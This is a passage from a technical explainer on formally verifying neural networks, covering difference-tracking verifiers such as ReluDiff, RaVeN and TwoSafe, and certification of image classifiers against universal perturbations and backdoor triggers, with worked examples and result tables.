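The term WΔz passes on the difference from the previous layer, and (W − W′)z′ adds the difference that this layer's weights cause. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ before rounding and 2x₁ − 2x₂ afterwards, where x₁ lies between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5. Subtracting one output range from the other puts the difference between −11.3 and 12.9. The formula gives the difference as 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

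Paulsen and colleagues also compared a network with itself. The differences are then zero in every layer, and ReluDiff proved this in less than a second. Two single-network verifiers failed to prove it when they were given both copies joined into one network. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly cannot prove it no matter how long it runs.

If the bounds are too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input and tries again. It chooses the input by its estimated effect on the difference between the outputs, because an input can strongly affect both outputs but barely change their difference.

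In their main experiments, Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 networks after cutting the weights from 32 bits to 16. With 30 minutes per problem, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, compared with 413 for ReluVal and 322 for DeepPoly. For one property of 42 collision-avoidance networks, ReluDiff needed about 66,000 input regions, while ReluVal needed over 66 million. The hardest case was a set of 100 problems on a digit classifier with 4,096 neurons, in which every pixel could vary slightly. ReluDiff proved 22 of them, and the other tools proved none. A follow-up, *NeuroDiff* (2020), reduced the approximation error further with new convex bounds.

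If both runs use the same network, W − W′ is zero, so the term it multiplies disappears and any biases cancel. But the inputs differ, so the verifier has to start from the permitted difference between them, rather than from zero, and calculate how each layer changes it.

### RaVeN's four steps

RaVeN accepts properties that relate any fixed number k of runs. Each input lies in a box around a given point, and further constraints limit the difference between any two inputs. The requirement on the outputs may join linear inequalities with "and" and "or".

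1. RaVeN makes one copy of the network for each run and bounds every neuron in each copy separately, using an existing verifier such as DeepZ or DeepPoly.
2. For each pair of runs, it propagates bounds on the differences between corresponding neurons.
3. It turns the bounds from both steps into linear constraints on every layer.
4. It adds the output requirement and passes everything to a MILP solver.

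Only the output requirement needs integer variables. For the properties that Banerjee and colleagues tested on classifiers, k inputs and m outputs require k(m + 1) of them, however many ReLUs the network has. Five images and ten classes, for example, require 55. RaVeN avoids integer variables for the ReLUs by approximating every unstable one, which makes it incomplete.

The second step uses a format for bounds that Banerjee and colleagues call DiffPoly. For each neuron, DiffPoly stores bounds on three quantities: the value in one run, the value in the other run, and the difference between them. Each quantity has a lower and an upper bound, each stored both as a number and as a linear function of earlier neurons, for a total of 12 bounds. The linear bounds on a difference may use earlier differences as well as earlier values from either run.

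### From one layer to the next

Weighted sums cause no loss of precision, because Δa = WΔz is exact. DiffPoly uses WΔz as both the lower and the upper linear bound on Δa.

For a ReLU, DiffPoly can use the sign of its input in each run. If neither run can change sign, the difference Δz is an exact linear function:

| Input a in one run | Input a′ in the other run | Δz |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive | Never positive | 0 |
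| Never negative | Never negative | Δa |
| Never negative | Never positive | a |
| Never positive | Never negative | −a′ |

Five more combinations have an unstable ReLU in at least one run. For these, DiffPoly subtracts the linear bounds of the separate runs, so the upper bound on Δz is the upper bound on z minus the lower bound on z′.

DiffPoly can also use the sign of the difference Δa to bound Δz, with the same bounds that underlie the interleaving twin-network encoding. If Δa is never negative, then 0 ≤ Δz ≤ Δa. If Δa is never positive, then Δa ≤ Δz ≤ 0. If Δa can have either sign, DiffPoly bounds Δz with the encoding's two lines.

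Several of these bounds are often valid for the same neuron. DiffPoly keeps only one lower and one upper linear bound for each difference, because keeping more would slow down the propagation. It chooses the lower and upper bounds that give the tightest values over the known ranges. The final linear program includes all the valid bounds.

#### Why the bounds are sound

When the difference Δa = a − a′ is never negative, the rule says that Δz lies between 0 and Δa. If both inputs have the same sign, Δz is either Δa or 0. If a is at least zero and a′ is negative, then Δz = a, which is at least zero and less than a − a′. The rule therefore holds for every real pair of runs, and Banerjee and colleagues prove the same for each of the other rules. Since no step excludes a real pair, the constraints of the final program allow all of them, along with some combinations of values that cannot occur.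 If the program finds no violation among all these combinations, the network has none.

#### Sigmoid and tanh

DiffPoly also handles smooth activation functions. By the mean value theorem, g(a) − g(a′) equals Δa times the slope of g at some point between a and a′. If the slope stays between p and q over the range of both runs and Δa is never negative, then pΔa ≤ Δz ≤ qΔa. For example, the sigmoid's slope lies between about 0.105 and 0.25 for inputs from −2 to 2, so if one input in that range exceeds the other by 0.4, the outputs differ by between about 0.042 and 0.1.

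If Δa is never positive, p and q swap. If Δa can be positive or negative, DiffPoly again uses two straight lines. When p = 0 and q = 1, these are the same lines it uses for ReLU. The slopes of sigmoid and tanh are greatest at zero and decrease on either side, so finding p and q takes almost no time.

#### Substituting back to the inputs

DiffPoly keeps the dependencies between neurons by substituting its linear bounds on the differences backward until they are in terms of the inputs, as CROWN does for the neurons of a single run. It computes a range at every stage of the substitution and keeps the tightest range.

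The small network from the first section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the gain. Each of its two inputs lies between 0 and 1 and may differ by up to 0.1 between the two runs.

1. Both Δa₁ and Δa₂ lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The first ReLU is stable, so Δz₁ = Δa₁. The second is unstable, so Δz₂ ≤ (Δa₂ + 0.2)/2.
2. Inserting the ranges bounds the output difference by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.
3. Substituting back to the inputs gives 1.5Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂ + 0.1, which is at most 0.3.

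The true maximum is 0.2, and the separate output ranges of the two runs give 2.

### A property that only the difference proves

The main example in Banerjee and colleagues' paper is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

a₁ = x₁ − x₂, a₂ = −2x₁ + x₂, s = ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂)

The network has two classes, A and B, with scores s and −s. The input (14, 11) belongs to class A and (11, 14) to class B. A tie counts as correct. An attacker adds the same perturbation to both inputs, changing each coordinate by at most 6. For every such perturbation, the network must classify at least one of the two inputs correctly.

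Checking the inputs one at a time cannot prove this, even with a complete verifier, because each can be misclassified. The perturbation (−6, 6) turns the first input into (8, 17), where s = −1. The perturbation (6, −6) turns the second into (17, 8), where s = 9. These results leave open whether a single perturbation can misclassify both inputs.

Since both inputs receive the same perturbation, they always differ by 3 in x₁ and −3 in x₂, so Δa₁ = 3 + 3 = 6 and Δa₂ = −6 − 3 = −9. Each difference has a fixed sign, so the simple ReLU rules apply. The table compares the results with those of interval propagation on each run.

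| Quantity | First run | Second run | Difference, from separate ranges | Difference, tracked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −9 to 15 | −15 to 9 | −18 to 30 | 6 |
| a₂ | −35 to 1 | −26 to 10 | −45 to 27 | −9 |
| ReLU(a₁) | 0 to 15 | 0 to 9 | −9 to 15 | 0 to 6 |
| ReLU(a₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | −10 to 1 | −9 to 0 |
| s | −1 to 15 | −10 to 9 | −10 to 25 | 0 to 15 |

A perturbation misclassifies both inputs only if s is negative in the first run and positive in the second, which would make the difference negative. The separate ranges allow this, but the tracked difference is never below zero, so no such perturbation exists. The tracked range is still not exact, because it extends above 9 and the true difference never does.

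#### What the linear program adds

In this example the difference bounds are enough by themselves. Other properties also need bounds on the individual runs, so RaVeN ends with a linear program that contains both. An input's margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The program minimises the larger of the two inputs' margins over all perturbations. If the minimum is at least zero, at least one of the two inputs is classified correctly under every perturbation.

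Banerjee and colleagues solved three versions of the program for this network:

| Constraints | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds from inputs to outputs, with the runs linked only at the inputs | −5.306 |
| Triangle constraints at every ReLU, with the runs linked only at the inputs | −1.564 |
| The same, plus the difference constraints | 0 |

The top row is a method that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2023. Only the bottom row proves the requirement.

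The result of −1.564 is a false alarm that comes from the perturbation (−6, −1.84). At this perturbation, a₁ is −1.16 in the first run and −7.16 in the second, so ReLU(a₁) is zero in both. But the triangle for the second run allows any output up to 2.94, and the program's solution uses 2.94 for the second run and 0 for the first. These values are allowed separately but cannot occur together, because a₁ is larger in the first run and a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. The constraint Δz₁ ≥ 0 excludes this pair.

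### Results for monotonicity

Banerjee and colleagues tested monotonicity, which compares two runs, and several properties in which one perturbation applies to many images. For monotonicity, they took a record from a dataset, let one feature vary by up to ε and kept the others fixed. The output had to move in the required direction whenever the feature rose.

Difference tracking suits this property well because the sign of the input difference is fixed, so in the first layer the sign of each Δa depends only on the sign of one weight. DiffPoly can prove the property without a linear program if its lower bound on the output difference is at least zero.

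| Data and network | Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, tanh, 980 parameters | Pasado | 94% for small ε, 2% for ε = 4 | 36.7 s |
| Adult income, tanh, 980 parameters | RaVeN | 92% for small ε, 66% for ε = 4 | 4.23 s |
| Boston house prices, ReLU, 312 parameters | Liu and colleagues' verifier | 98 of 98 records for ε = 10, 20 and 30 | 0.25 s |
| Boston house prices, ReLU, 312 parameters | DiffPoly alone | 96, 95 and 95 of 98 records | 0.02 s |

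The percentages for the income data are averages over five features that should be monotone. Pasado, a verifier for smooth activation functions, was slightly better for small changes but proved almost nothing for large ones. On the same network, DiffPoly without the linear program took 0.87 seconds and performed about as well as Pasado. On the house price data, the older verifier proved more than DiffPoly but took about 12 times as long. These networks are tiny, and Banerjee and colleagues had trained the one for house prices to be monotone, which probably made the proofs easier.

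They also split the range of the varying feature ten times and verified each piece separately. For global robustness, such a split can miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a cut. This isn't a problem for monotonicity, because neighbouring pieces share an endpoint, so if the output never falls within any piece, it never falls over the whole range.

### Cost with more runs

Every pair of runs needs its own DiffPoly analysis, so five runs require 10 analyses and 20 runs require 190. The worst-case time for each analysis grows with the cube of the number of neurons. In practice, the solver takes most of the time. For an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters, RaVeN averaged 185 seconds per batch of five images, 162 of them in the solver.

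The separate analyses are much faster, taking about 16 seconds for the same batch, but extra time would not have improved their bounds. Banerjee and colleagues also compared RaVeN with MNBaB and α,β-CROWN, two verifiers that can use extra time because they split cases. On a ReLU network that reads strings of 20 handwritten binary digits, RaVeN took 5 seconds, while the other two took 209 and 186 seconds. With the same perturbation of up to 0.25 applied to all 20 images, RaVeN proved that the network would misread at most 10 digits on average. The other two could only prove upper bounds of 18 and 18.5, because they treated the images as independent.

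### When tracking differences helps little

The bounds on a difference are tight only if the difference is small compared with the range of each run. In the earlier example of a single ReLU, the input lies between −1 and 1 in both runs. The table shows the upper bound on the difference between the two outputs.

| Largest difference between the inputs | Separate triangles | Difference lines | True maximum |
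|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Tracking the difference has no benefit when the limit is 1. When the limit is 2, which is no restriction, the difference lines alone are worse than the separate bounds. RaVeN loses no precision in these cases because it can still use the separate bounds, but the additional analysis is wasted.

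Even an exact value of Δa does not always give a tight bound on Δz. If Δa is exactly 6 and the ReLU is unstable in both runs, Δz can still be anything from 0 to 6 under the rule. If Δa is 60, the range is 0 to 60. In the lender's network, reversing the illness flag changes each first-layer sum by exactly the flag's weight. The difference bounds are therefore useful when these weights are small, but large weights can make them too loose to prove anything.

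Monotonicity proofs can also fail when positive and negative contributions mix in deeper layers and make the sign of some Δa uncertain. The two lines then allow the outputs of that ReLU to differ between the two runs even when its inputs are equal. This can push the lower bound for the whole network below zero, even though the network is monotone.

Difference bounds are also less informative when a property depends on which score is highest. If two classes score 3.0 and 2.9 in one run and each score can change by up to 0.1 in the other, their order may reverse, whereas scores of 3.0 and 1.0 would stay in the same order. The bound on the change is the same in both cases, so the proof must also account for how far apart the scores are within a run.

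In the example with two ReLUs, bounding the difference was enough only because the inputs belonged to opposite classes. If both had belonged to class A, misclassifying both would have required s to be negative in both runs. The perturbation (−6, 6) produces −1 and −10, whose difference of 9 is within the tracked range of 0 to 15. We need bounds on the individual runs to determine whether both values can be negative.

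Difference constraints can still help with properties of this kind, because the linear program combines them with the individual bounds. For one classifier of colour photographs under a shared perturbation, they raised the accuracy RaVeN could guarantee from 15% to 37%. If the combined constraints are still too loose, a verifier can split the ReLUs into cases.

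## How TwoSafe tracks two inputs with zonotopes

RaVeN compares runs whose inputs lie in boxes around given points. TwoSafe, which Athavale, Teuber and colleagues presented in June 2026, covers pairs of nearby inputs anywhere in a large region, often a network's whole input domain. It describes both runs and their difference with zonotopes, shapes that can be passed through a layer of weights without loss of precision. The main difficulty was using zonotopes to represent every pair of inputs at most ε apart and no others.

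### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre and a set of generators. Each generator is a fixed vector with its own variable, which can take any value from −1 to 1. Multiplying each generator by its variable and adding the results to the centre gives a point of the zonotope. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes the shape as a convex polytope with central symmetry. In one dimension it is an interval. The interval from l to u has the centre c = (l + u)/2 and one generator r = (u − l)/2, so each point is x = c + r·e, where e is the generator's variable.

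The small network from the first section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, shows how a verifier uses zonotopes:

1. The inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.
2. The weighted sums are a₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and a₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. This step is exact. Adding the sizes of the generators to the centre, or subtracting them from it, gives the ranges [0, 2] and [−1, 1].
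3. The first ReLU is stable and changes nothing. The second is unstable and needs an approximation, z₂ = 0.5a₂ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃, where the new variable e₃ stands for the approximation error.
4. The output is 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies in [0, 2.5].

The rule in the third step comes from the verifier DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. The rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). Linear bound propagation gives the same upper bound of 2.5. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues print 0.5 instead of 0.25 for both constants in z₂, which is also sound but doubles the approximation error, and they obtain [0, 3].

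### Adding a third zonotope for the difference

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) developed differential zonotopes to compare two networks on the same input, as ReluDiff does. Their tool, VeryDiff, carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each run and one for the difference. All three share the variables that describe the input. A pair of values counts as possible only if a single choice of these variables produces both values and their difference.

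When both runs use the same network, Δa = WΔz holds exactly, as in RaVeN. If a ReLU is unstable in both runs and Δa lies between −d and d, VeryDiff's rule is

Δz = Δa/2 + (d/2)·e

with a new variable e. This describes the same region as the two lines in the interleaving twin-network encoding. For a range that is not symmetric around zero, the two lines are not parallel. A zonotope can represent only parallel ones, so its region is larger.

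If the ReLU is unstable in one run and its input is never negative in the other, the rule adds a multiple of the unstable value to Δa or subtracts one from it. The result is precise only if the difference and the unstable run share variables.

### Encoding two inputs that are close together

VeryDiff starts with a difference of zero because both networks receive the same input, but for global robustness, the zonotopes must describe two different inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. The first four rows of the table show the obvious encodings, and the last row shows theirs.

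| Encoding | x | x′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same variable for both inputs | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.1e₂ |
| Separate variables, subtracted | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ |
| Separate variables, independent difference | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.1e₃ |
| Second input as a shifted copy of the first | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.1e₂ | −0.1e₂ |
| Differential halo | 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ | 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃ | 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃ |

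Using the same variable is unsound because the analysis would miss pairs such as x = 0 and x′ = 0.1. The difference appears to range from −0.1 to 0.1, but x and x′ are always equal, so only pairs of identical inputs satisfy all three expressions.

If the two inputs have separate variables, subtracting one from the other gives a difference of up to 1, ten times the limit. A linear program could impose the limit at the end, but the analysis would already have used the loose range at every layer.

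Treating the difference x − x′ as independent of the inputs gives it the right range, but the bounds become too loose when the analysis combines the difference with an input. For example, the analysis computes [−0.6, 0.1] as the range of (x − x′) − 0.5x, while the true range is [−0.55, 0.05].

Treating x′ as a shifted copy of x is sound, but x′ can then range from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier may report a violation at −0.1, which is outside the region. Shrinking the shared generator to 0.4 keeps x′ inside the region but restricts x to [0.1, 0.9], which makes the encoding unsound again.

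The halo encoding gives the two inputs a shared generator of size r − ε/2 and gives each input a private generator of size ε/2. In the example, the shared variable sets a point m between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input can independently move up to 0.05 away from m. The two inputs are therefore at most 0.1 apart, and both stay within [0, 1].

The encoding also includes every permitted pair. If the midpoint of the pair lies between 0.05 and 0.95, it can serve as m. If the midpoint is below 0.05, both inputs are between 0 and 0.1, so m = 0.05 works. Similarly, m = 0.95 works if the midpoint is above 0.95. Since the encoding is exact, it gives the true range of [−0.55, 0.05] in the calculation above.

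For a network with several inputs, each input has its own three variables. In the small example network with ε = 0.1, subtracting the two output zonotopes bounds the difference by 0.7, because the ReLU errors of the two runs add up. The difference zonotope gives a bound of 0.3, the same as RaVeN's DiffPoly. The true maximum is 0.2.

### Splitting generators instead of the input box

If the zonotopes are too loose for a proof, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by cutting the range of one variable, so that −1 ≤ e ≤ 0 in one part and 0 ≤ e ≤ 1 in the other. For each part, it halves that variable's generator and moves the centre. Giving both runs the same half of the input interval would miss pairs with one input in each half.

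When TwoSafe splits the shared variable in the example, the first part becomes

x = 0.275 + 0.225e₁ + 0.05e₂, x′ = 0.275 + 0.225e₁ + 0.05e₃

Both inputs range over [0, 0.55] in the first part and [0.45, 1] in the second, so the ranges overlap by exactly ε. For example, the pair 0.48 and 0.52 belongs to both parts, with m = 0.5. No pair falls between the parts, because every pair corresponds to some choice of the variables, and every value of the split variable lies in one half or the other.

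TwoSafe can also split a private variable. Splitting e₂ narrows the range of the difference from [−0.1, 0.1] to [−0.1, 0.05] in one part and [−0.05, 0.1] in the other. To choose which variable to split, TwoSafe estimates how strongly each one affects the outputs. It adjusts these estimates for scale because private generators are usually much smaller than shared ones.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the halo encoding is exact and that a generator split loses no pairs. They proved the correctness of the final check and of the whole algorithm by hand, relying on VeryDiff's proofs for the layers. The two Isabelle theorems don't account for floating-point rounding, whereas DeepZ does.

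### Symmetric confidence-based robustness

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues also changed the property. In the earlier, asymmetric definition, no input within ε of a confident prediction may have a different class. The symmetric definition forbids a change of class only if both predictions are confident:

∀ x, x′ : ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ∧ conf(N(x)) > κ ∧ conf(N(x′)) > κ ⟹ class(N(x)) = class(N(x′))

The paper's one-dimensional example is a classifier with the scores x and 0. It chooses the first class for positive x, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from zero. With κ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the symmetric property holds because inputs confidently assigned to different classes are at least 2.2 apart. The asymmetric property fails because the input 1.1 is confidently in the first class, while −0.4 is in the second with a confidence of about 0.60. For this classifier, the symmetric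 property holds for perturbations twice as large.

The choice between the two properties depends on what the user does with uncertain predictions. Suppose κ is 0.8 and the network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, but someone may have slightly altered the image beforehand. The asymmetric property guarantees that the network would also classify the original image as a dog. The symmetric property allows the network to classify the original as a cat with 60% confidence.

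This is acceptable if the user sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a person, because any two nearby predictions the user accepts will then agree. It does not stop an attacker from making confident predictions uncertain, which could overload the reviewers. A user who acts on every prediction needs the asymmetric version.

If a network has the asymmetric property at some threshold, it also has the symmetric property at that threshold and all higher ones. A counterexample to the symmetric property therefore also refutes the asymmetric one.

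### The final linear program

After the last layer, TwoSafe has to decide whether the three output zonotopes allow a violation. For every two different classes j and k, it asks a linear-programming solver for values of the variables that meet three conditions:

- In the first run, score j exceeds every other score by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)).
- In the second run, score k exceeds every other score by at least the same amount.
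- The difference between the two runs agrees with the difference zonotope.

If no pair of classes has a solution, the current part of the problem is safe. If one does, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs. The search ends if they violate the property; otherwise, TwoSafe splits the current part. For the asymmetric property, the required gap for the second run is zero.

The logarithm replaces the piecewise approximation of softmax used by Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues. If class j has a probability of at least κ, every other class has a probability of at most 1 − κ. The ratio of j's probability to that of any other class is then at least κ/(1 − κ), and the logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two classes' scores.

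This condition is exact for two classes, but with more classes it also admits some predictions with confidence below κ. For five classes and κ = 0.9, the required lead is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If the other four scores are equal, this lead gives a confidence of 0.69. For κ = 0.99, the lowest admitted confidence is 0.96. Teuber and colleagues prove that this error never exceeds the older method's maximum error and that it shrinks to zero as κ approaches 1, unlike the older method's fixed allowance.

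The required lead also makes the difference bounds useful for classification, because it excludes predictions whose top scores are almost equal. At κ = 0.9, the lead of j over k must fall from at least 2.20 to zero or below to violate the asymmetric property. To violate the symmetric property, it must fall to −2.20, a total change of about 4.39. If the difference zonotope rules out the required change, it proves the property without further information about the individual runs.

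Teuber and colleagues observed this effect when they compared original and compressed networks. Tracking differences slowed proofs that two networks always choose the same class. But when the proofs only had to cover inputs on which the original network was at least 99% confident, tracking differences made some of them up to 677 times faster. On a classifier of particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), VeryDiff proved 77 confidence-based properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 18.

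### Results on four networks

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks:

- **Law** predicts bar exam results from 4 inputs and has 7 ReLUs.
- **LHC** classifies particle jets from 16 inputs and has 80 ReLUs.
- **ACAS Xu** is one of the collision-avoidance networks, with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers.
- **HAR** recognises activities such as walking and standing from 561 inputs and has 500 ReLUs.

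The proofs cover the whole normalised input region for every network except ACAS Xu. Each run had a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The table shows selected results, and a time alone means that TwoSafe proved the property.

| Network | ε | Threshold κ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | 58 s |
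| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify. The penalty on large weights during its training probably helped. TwoSafe proved all its HAR results without splitting, so one pass through the layers and one round of linear programs were enough. For the symmetric property of ACAS Xu, it needed 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6.

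The symmetric property is weaker, but checking it directly can take longer. For LHC at 0.9, the symmetric proof took 38 seconds and the asymmetric proof took 0.7 seconds. The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one, so someone who needs only the symmetric guarantee could try the asymmetric check first. For the same reason, HAR's symmetric counterexample at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6 also refutes the asymmetric property, a case the table leaves open because TwoSafe ran out of memory.

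The baseline was the earlier two-copy method with Marabou, which Athavale, Teuber and colleagues extended to the symmetric property. On Law, both tools finished in about two seconds. On HAR, the baseline ran out of memory every time. On LHC, it timed out at a threshold of 0.99 and returned spurious counterexamples at all lower thresholds, usually within three seconds. It also returned spurious counterexamples for the symmetric property of ACAS Xu at 0.6 and 0.7, and timed out on the other ACAS Xu problems. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues attribute the spurious counterexamples to the softmax approximation. They put its error at up to 0.40 for five classes, although the published formula gives about 0.34.

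These guarantees apply to very small perturbations. Most of the successful proofs use ε = 0.001, which for HAR is 1/2,000 of each input's range. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the HAR properties only at thresholds of 0.9 and above. At ε = 0.1, it proved only the tiny Law network robust.

A limit on HAR's inputs also doesn't directly limit the error in a sensor. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the 561 inputs are time and frequency features that accompany the accelerometer and gyroscope signals. A small disturbance of a signal could change some features by more than ε. But the proof covers every combination of feature values in the region, including many that no real movement could produce.

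The ACAS Xu results need the most caution. Three of the five inputs vary only within narrow intervals, between 0.05 and 0.08 wide on the normalised scale. The guarantee may also be empty, if no prediction in this region exceeds the threshold. TwoSafe checks for confident predictions only at the centres of its zonotopes, and it found some for the other three networks but none for ACAS Xu. A dedicated search might find one. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues also suggest adding a search for counterexamples, which could resolve some of the timeouts.

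## Certifying a classifier against one perturbation applied to many inputs

TwoSafe compares two nearby inputs that can lie anywhere in a large region. By contrast, an attacker who puts a sticker on a camera lens changes every photograph in the same way, and has to design the sticker before knowing what the camera will see. In 2017, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that one small change, called a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), can make an image classifier fail on most images.

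A verifier can limit the damage on k given images x₁, …, xₖ with correct classes y₁, …, yₖ. If ε limits the perturbation u and s is the permitted share of errors, the requirement is

∀ u : ‖u‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ class(N(xᵢ + u)) ≠ yᵢ for at most s·k of the k images

With s = 30% and k = 20, for example, no single perturbation may cause more than six errors. Seven runs with the same u are enough to refute this, so the property is 7-safety. Verifiers compute the smallest s they can prove. They usually report it as a certified accuracy, a proven lower bound on the share of the k images that the network classifies correctly, whichever u the attacker chooses.

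The product network for this property has k copies, so the number of neurons grows with k, but the number of unknown inputs stays the same because the images are constants and only u varies. For 28 × 28 images, u has 784 coordinates whether k is 2 or 200. In a global robustness query, however, the second copy doubles the number of unknown inputs.

An exact MILP could need 40,000 binary variables for 20 images and a network with 2,000 unstable ReLUs. Like RaVeN, the methods below therefore approximate the ReLUs and use binary variables only for the requirement on the outputs.

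### Why separate certificates underestimate robustness

Any local robustness verifier can certify accuracy against a shared perturbation, because an image that withstands every perturbation also withstands the shared one. But checking the images separately lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each image.

Suppose u is a single number between −0.1 and 0.1, and a verifier has derived these lower bounds on the margins of two images:

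margin 1 ≥ 0.05 + u, margin 2 ≥ 0.05 − u

The first bound falls to −0.05 at u = −0.1, and the second falls to −0.05 at u = 0.1. Neither image can be certified on its own, so checking them separately gives a certified accuracy of zero. But the average of the two bounds is 0.05 for every u, so at least one of them is always positive. No single perturbation can make the network misclassify both images, so the certified accuracy is at least 50%.

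### Counting errors with an integer program

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, published the first certification method for this property that works on any trained network without access to its training data. It has three steps:

1. For each image i and each wrong class j, linear bound propagation gives a lower bound aᵢⱼ·u + bᵢⱼ on the lead of the correct class over class j. The calculation treats the image as a constant, so the bounds for all images are functions of the same u.
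2. Binary variables mark the wrong class with the lowest bound for each image. One more variable, qᵢ, is 1 if that bound is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. A MILP solver finds the u that makes the average of the qᵢ as small as possible. This minimum is the certified accuracy.

The separate method uses the same linear bounds but replaces each with its lowest value, bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This discards the information about which u produces that value.

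Adding a third image to the example, with the bound 0.02 + 0.5u, shows how the program counts failures. An image fails when its bound is not positive, which happens at u ≤ −0.05 for the first image, u ≥ 0.05 for the second, and u ≤ −0.04 for the third. The worst case is u ≤ −0.05, where the first and third images fail together. The certified accuracy is therefore one third, while the separate method still gives zero.

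For 100 images and ten classes, the program has 1,000 binary variables, regardless of the network's size. The solver finds the exact minimum for the linear bounds it is given, so any loss of precision comes from those bounds.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with 100 random images at a time. The table shows averages over three runs.

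| Network | ε | Images certified separately | Images certified together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small, standard training | 6/255 | 81% | 86% |
| Digits, small, standard training | 8/255 | 52% | 63% |
| Digits, large, standard training | 4/255 | 42% | 45% |
| Digits, large, standard training | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Photographs, two residual blocks, trained against attacks | 3/255 | 29% | 33% |
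| Photographs, four residual blocks, trained against attacks | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The gain is largest when many images narrowly fail the separate test. When the linear bounds are very loose, a single u can make them all negative, so counting more carefully does not help.

A network can have a low certified accuracy without being vulnerable. In one comparison at ε = 16/255, a network with standard training had a certified accuracy of 0.33%, but the strongest of three attacks only lowered its accuracy from 99.03% to 98.62%. A network trained to have tight interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 95.66% and an accuracy of 98.59% under attack. The paper labels both as CIFAR-10 classifiers, though accuracies this high suggest that they classify digits.

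#### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is also a shared perturbation, which an attacker teaches the network to recognise by tampering with its training data. Zeng and colleagues planted a trigger that changed each pixel by at most 5/255. The network's certified accuracy collapsed before ε reached 5/255, unlike that of the same network trained on clean data. Certification could not detect a trigger that changed pixels by the full range from black to white, because no useful certificate exists for such a large ε.

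For large triggers, they used an indirect method. They trained ten networks on the suspect data with a procedure that defends against ordinary attacks, then calculated each class's certified accuracy on random noise. The class that the trigger was meant to produce stood out. Such a result is evidence of tampering but doesn't prove it, and the data may have been tampered with even if no class stands out.

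### From a sample to the whole population

A certificate for 100 images says nothing definite about the next one. Zeng and colleagues bridge the gap with statistics.

Suppose the k images are independent random draws from the population, and let u* be the perturbation that does the most damage to the population as a whole. The argument goes as follows:

1. The network and the population determine u*, so it doesn't depend on which images are in the sample. The share of sampled images certified at u* is therefore an ordinary average of independent draws.
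2. By a standard inequality, this average exceeds its population value by more than t with probability at most ξ.
3. The MILP's minimum over all perturbations is no higher than the sample's value at u*. The population value at u* is in turn no higher than the network's true accuracy there, because certified images are always correct.

With a confidence of at least 1 − ξ, the accuracy on the population is therefore at least the certified accuracy minus t, whatever perturbation the attacker chooses. The deduction t is the solution of

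(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/k)·ln(1/ξ)

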